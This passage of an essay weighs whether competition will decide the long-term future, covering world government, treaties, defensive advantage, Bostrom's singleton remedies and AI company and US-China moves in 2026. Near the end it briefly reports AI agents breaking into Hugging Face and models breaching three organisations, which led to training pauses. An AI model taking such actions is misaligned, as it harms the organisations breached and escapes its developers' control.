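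Another critic distinguished friends, who stay loyal when loyalty is inconvenient, from strategic partners, who leave. Evolution gave people real affection partly because their ancestors could not work out the best strategy in every case. A sufficiently capable AI could, and it could also explore or punish cheats when useful without feeling curiosity or anger. It might then treat people well only while they were useful to it.

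The ForeCast interview also questions whether competition will favor human values in the future just because it did in the past. Carlsmith imagines a small fish that creates a middle-sized fish, which can now create a big one. The middle-sized fish has reason to be glad the process got this far, but the big fish would eat it. Competition may likewise have produced human values, but they could still lose if it continues.

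Millidge conceded much of this. He answered that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so reliably, and that advanced minds may commonly cooperate with each other without including humans. In the talk, he suggested that people might keep a place among AI systems by linking their brains to computers so they could communicate at similar speed. Faster communication would address one of people's weaknesses as partners, but would not by itself make them strong enough to retaliate.

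## What could keep competition from deciding the outcome

People can safely stop competing only if their rivals cannot take advantage of it, and Assadi asks what could make that possible. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world somewhere almost no one would have chosen to go, as happened when farming spread. Such a future must differ significantly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have picked if they could have decided beforehand. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and a future can contain competition without being evolutionary. If people set up markets or elections for a purpose, the competition within them is part of what they chose. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied also counts as chosen.

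In Assadi's view, any of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong defensive advantage, where holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Each would make it possible to choose, without ensuring a good choice.

### A world government

A national government can stop a harmful but profitable practice because it can punish anyone who adopts it. A world government could do the same everywhere, so no country would gain by allowing what the others had banned.

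No state has ruled the whole world, but smaller unions offer a partial precedent. Between 1781 and 1789 the United States was a loose confederation whose Congress could ask the states for money but not tax anyone. Assadi is unsure whether to call it one state or many. The states then gave a new federal government the power to tax and to regulate trade between them. Independent governments can therefore give up power voluntarily, though these thirteen were neighbours that had just won a war together.

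National elites might hand over power to international bodies in a similar way. Most of these bodies cannot use force today. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot stop the country from building one. A new ideology could also unite many countries. In the year 600, someone wondering whether one state would ever rule the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

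Conquest could also end competition. Industrialisation raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. If a country with 15% today grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world, it would end up with about three-quarters of world output (Assadi gives 95% as a looser illustration). However, growth might speed up in several countries together, and a poorer country with nuclear weapons could still deter a much richer one.

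Even if a world government arose, it might not last. Assadi points out that even a million years of rule would be only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life. If that time is a billion years, the fraction is 0.1%.

### Agreements between independent powers

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey were at risk of overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, far enough apart that their nets didn't interfere with each other. Each fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved on by one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom explained that the fishers enforced the rules themselves, because anyone whose turn it was at a good place would be there and would notice an intruder.

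States have also agreed to restrain themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Agreement was easier because the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, richer countries paid into a fund for poorer ones, and manufacturers could develop substitutes at a tolerable price. It is much harder when restraint means giving up a large advantage.

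Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational rivals may fail to agree. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each 10, and both know the stronger country has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker one. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger country between 50 and 70 is better for both.

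The two countries may still fight if they disagree about the odds, which is likely when each keeps its strength secret. A country cannot easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack without helping its enemy find them. They may also fight because the stronger country cannot bind itself to keep a deal. If receiving 60% of the territory raised its chance of winning a later war to 80%, it could soon demand more, so the weaker country may prefer to fight now.

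New institutions and technology might help rivals enforce agreements. Assadi mentions a proposal that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit money and lose it if they cheat. If cheating is worth 10 and inspectors catch half of all cheats, each deposit has to be more than 20 to deter it. Rivals might also jointly build robots that enforce a treaty automatically, but each side could hide a flaw in the shared design. A 2015 contest asked programmers to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate but approved fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material.

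Some AI researchers expect advanced systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is unconvinced, because the code of a system built like today's may be no easier to read than a human brain. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

### Defence that is cheaper than attack

If every group could defend what it had with few resources, none would need its neighbours' agreement to keep it. Assadi gives a possible precedent for this defensive advantage: the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who for thousands of years did not have to compete with farmers because farmers could not reach them.

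The main weakness of this protection is that a defensive advantage can be lost, and ships ended the one the Andaman Islanders had. Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858, and disease killed most of the islanders who had regular contact with the colony. The Sentinelese, who live on a smaller island nearby, still drive visitors away with arrows. But arrows would not stop a modern navy, and their isolation now depends largely on the restraint of the Indian government, whose law forbids anyone to approach.

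Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. Assadi notes that the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, but only after tens of billions of years. A defensive advantage also would not stop competition inside a territory. A community that no outsider can conquer may still lose its way of life if members who work longer hours or have more children outcompete the rest.

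### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi combines the three conditions in an inequality:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the chance that all three conditions fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21%, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. The later probabilities may be higher than they first seem because they depend on the earlier failures. For example, countries that could not form a shared government might also be bad at keeping treaties.

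The bound depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. This is open to doubt, although Assadi finds it hard to see how people could otherwise avoid one. None of the conditions has held worldwide since 1800, yet most people would probably choose today's world over that of 1800. Competition might again produce roughly what people want. If the chance of this without any of the conditions were one in five, the bound would fall to about 17%.

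The 21% figure could also be much too low, because it leaves out any risk in worlds where one of the conditions holds. For example, a world government might exist but never use its power. If competition still decided the outcome in a quarter of those worlds, the total would be about 41%. Assadi adds that the estimate should fall if people might die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI first. A 10% chance of that would reduce 21% to about 19%.

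The calculation is most useful against someone who dismisses the possibility that people will not choose their future. That person would have to be about 97% sure of a world government to bring the bound below 1% without changing the other two numbers. The calculation does not estimate the chance that the future will be bad.

### Bostrom's two remedies

Bostrom considers the narrower problem of how to protect "eudaemonic" minds, which remain conscious and keep interests such as friendship and art, from more efficient minds that have given these up. One remedy is to prevent the more efficient kind from arising. Advanced societies could probably stop accidental changes by using software to check that a copied mind is identical to the original and by scanning embryos for unwanted mutations.

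But new traits can also appear as minds grow, learn and combine with others, and nobody could predict all of these effects. Preventing them might require banning personal enhancement and social change, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would readily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. He does think banning particular dangers, such as powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, could make sense.

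His other remedy is to change which traits make a mind fit. A society could tax minds that hand over their mental functions to specialised modules, and use the money to support minds that do not. Suppose a module does one task 100 units more cheaply than a whole mind and another task 5 units more cheaply. If the society banned modules, it would lose both savings. If it instead taxed their use at 20 units per task, only the first task would be worth handing over, so the society would lose the saving of 5 but collect 20 for the minds it wants to protect. The less human minds that pay the tax could go on working and might even make everyone richer. They would be dangerous only if they reduced the resources available to eudaemonic minds.

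Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy, since a country that adopted it alone would fall behind. The country might repeal the tax as soon as it foresaw this, long before anyone conquered it. A singleton would have no outside rivals, but it would have to prevent challenges from within. If it wanted to settle other stars, it could wait until it knew how to build colonists who would keep its basic laws and pass them on.

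Bostrom defines "singleton" broadly, so the claim that only a singleton could keep competition from deciding the outcome is less drastic than it sounds. The term covers a democratic world government and a dictatorship, but also a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Some of what Assadi calls multilateral coordination would therefore qualify.

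Countries have tried to limit tax competition by treaty. In 2021, more than 130 agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. But in 2025 the United States rejected the deal, and the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of it. Agreements can limit competition in some of the ways a singleton could, but a powerful member may leave when the rules become inconvenient.

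### What central control could cost

A government strong enough to stop all harmful competition could also oppress everyone. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no freer country whose success might make them doubt their own system, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind. No foreign fleet could expose a world government's weakness the way Perry's warships exposed the shogunate's. Robin Hanson worries that organisations and legal systems decay with age, and that a world government would have no competitor to keep it efficient.

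Well-meaning rulers could also make a permanent mistake. If ten independent societies each had a one-in-five chance of making some disastrous moral error, the chance that all ten would make it would be about one in ten million, compared with one in five for a single world state. Real societies are not independent, because they copy each other's errors, but one that avoids an error can still show the others an alternative.

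AI could make mistakes last longer. Assadi suggests that AI systems might preserve a society's values indefinitely by correcting errors in their own code and resetting themselves if their goals drifted. This would preserve bad values as faithfully as good ones. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, but he also thinks a singleton could be a minimal structure that leaves room for experiment. A minimal structure would help only if its few basic laws were good or people could amend them.

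Another objection is that efforts may achieve very little in preventing what Dafoe calls "value erosion", the permanent loss of much of the future's potential to competition. Assadi measures the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability. He reasons that if competition is strong enough to overrule what people want, people should doubt their power to redirect it. This is a reason to expect less from such efforts but not to give up on them, since competition also strongly influenced CFC producers until governments changed the rules.

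Reducing one risk can also increase another. In the example above, raising the chance of a world government by 10 percentage points would lower the bound by only 3.5 points, because the other two conditions would have failed in only 35% of those cases. If more than 35% of the added world governments became permanent tyrannies, the effort would raise the chance of permanent tyranny by more than it lowered the chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote agreements between countries than a world government.

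### Whose control and whose welfare

The remedies protect different people:

| Remedy | Who has control | Whose welfare it protects |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Its rulers, and citizens only if they can replace them | Potentially everyone's, but only if the rulers care or must answer to citizens |
| Agreements between powers | The parties that sign, and their people only through them | People whom the agreed limits protect from harm |
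| Defensive advantage | Whoever rules each territory | Only that of people whose local rulers treat them well |
| Preventing harmful variants | Whoever decides what is harmful | That of existing kinds of people, at some cost to those who want to change |
| Taxes and subsidies | Whoever sets the rates | That of the groups that receive support |

None of the remedies secures both control and welfare for everyone. Assadi writes that a world government would enable "choice (by leaders)", and he defines an evolutionary future by what the dominant actors would have chosen. By that definition, if a dictator imposed a plan on billions of unwilling people, the future would not be evolutionary, because someone powerful had chosen it. Assadi would also count humanity as choosing its future if some group of people once decided the goals of the AI systems that then ran society. He adds that longer lives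 could let leaders stay in office indefinitely. In such cases, only a few people would gain the control that competition had denied to everyone.

Taxes and subsidies affect welfare most directly, but the people who receive support depend on whoever sets the rates. If recipients can vote on the rates, they also keep some control.

### AI developers in 2026

In 2026, the companies building the most advanced AI repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back, without knowing what their rivals would do. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*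 (2026).

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some work that summer. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks after its models breached three organisations. Neither company waited for its rivals to do the same. But the pauses were short or partial, and the companies had their own reasons to stop, since they could not reliably contain the models they were building.

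Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for broader restraint on 12 September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI said it had already been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

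Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each laboratory could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but proposals for a general slowdown depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI were also moving towards very large stock market listings, and the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

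The companies' statements would make sense in an assurance game, in which each company would rather pause as long as the other does too. Suppose each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 3 and one that pauses alone gets 0. A company should then pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. Outside evaluators could raise that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so confidence is not enough and companies that cheat must also face a penalty. The statements alone are not enough to tell which game the companies are in, because a company that meant to race would also like its rivals to slow down.

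On 29 September, the leading American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps could reveal dangerous behaviour, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop its models.

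Anthropic went further by itself on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while it strengthened safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work but would continue smaller-scale research. It had the money to absorb some delay, having raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier.

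In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would bind everyone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government stop a company from training or releasing a model, and argued that only a law could make every company comply. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had passed.

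Companies' choice between acting alone and acting together fits how much they would lose by delaying. If a company's models doubled in capability every four months, a six-week delay would leave it about 20% behind where it would have been, and a one-year delay almost 90% behind. Companies accepted the smaller loss voluntarily but asked for rules that would make rivals share larger ones.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Supporters of regulation answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. Both points may be right. Rules that favour large companies could still prevent a race, but they would also leave more control with those companies.

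The AI companies face a harder problem than Alanya's fishers, who could see each other's boats and limit who entered the fishery. A company can train a model without its rivals seeing, and American companies cannot limit which foreign companies compete with them.

### The United States and China

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel requires few concessions, since a warning about a runaway system could help both countries without slowing either down. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China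 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, by mid-November, it was not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing AI models before release. He also expected them to keep competing for supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen nine days later, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with President Xi's calls for international cooperation. Xi's position also suits China, which wants access to technology in which the United States leads, and Washington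 still restricts sales of advanced AI chips there.

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. If both countries kept to this, commanders would keep control over such actions, and civilians might be safer from a war that machines started by accident. But a weapon that waits for a human order can look the same from outside as one that does not. If machines react faster without human approval, a government that suspects its rival of cheating will have a strong reason to cheat as well.
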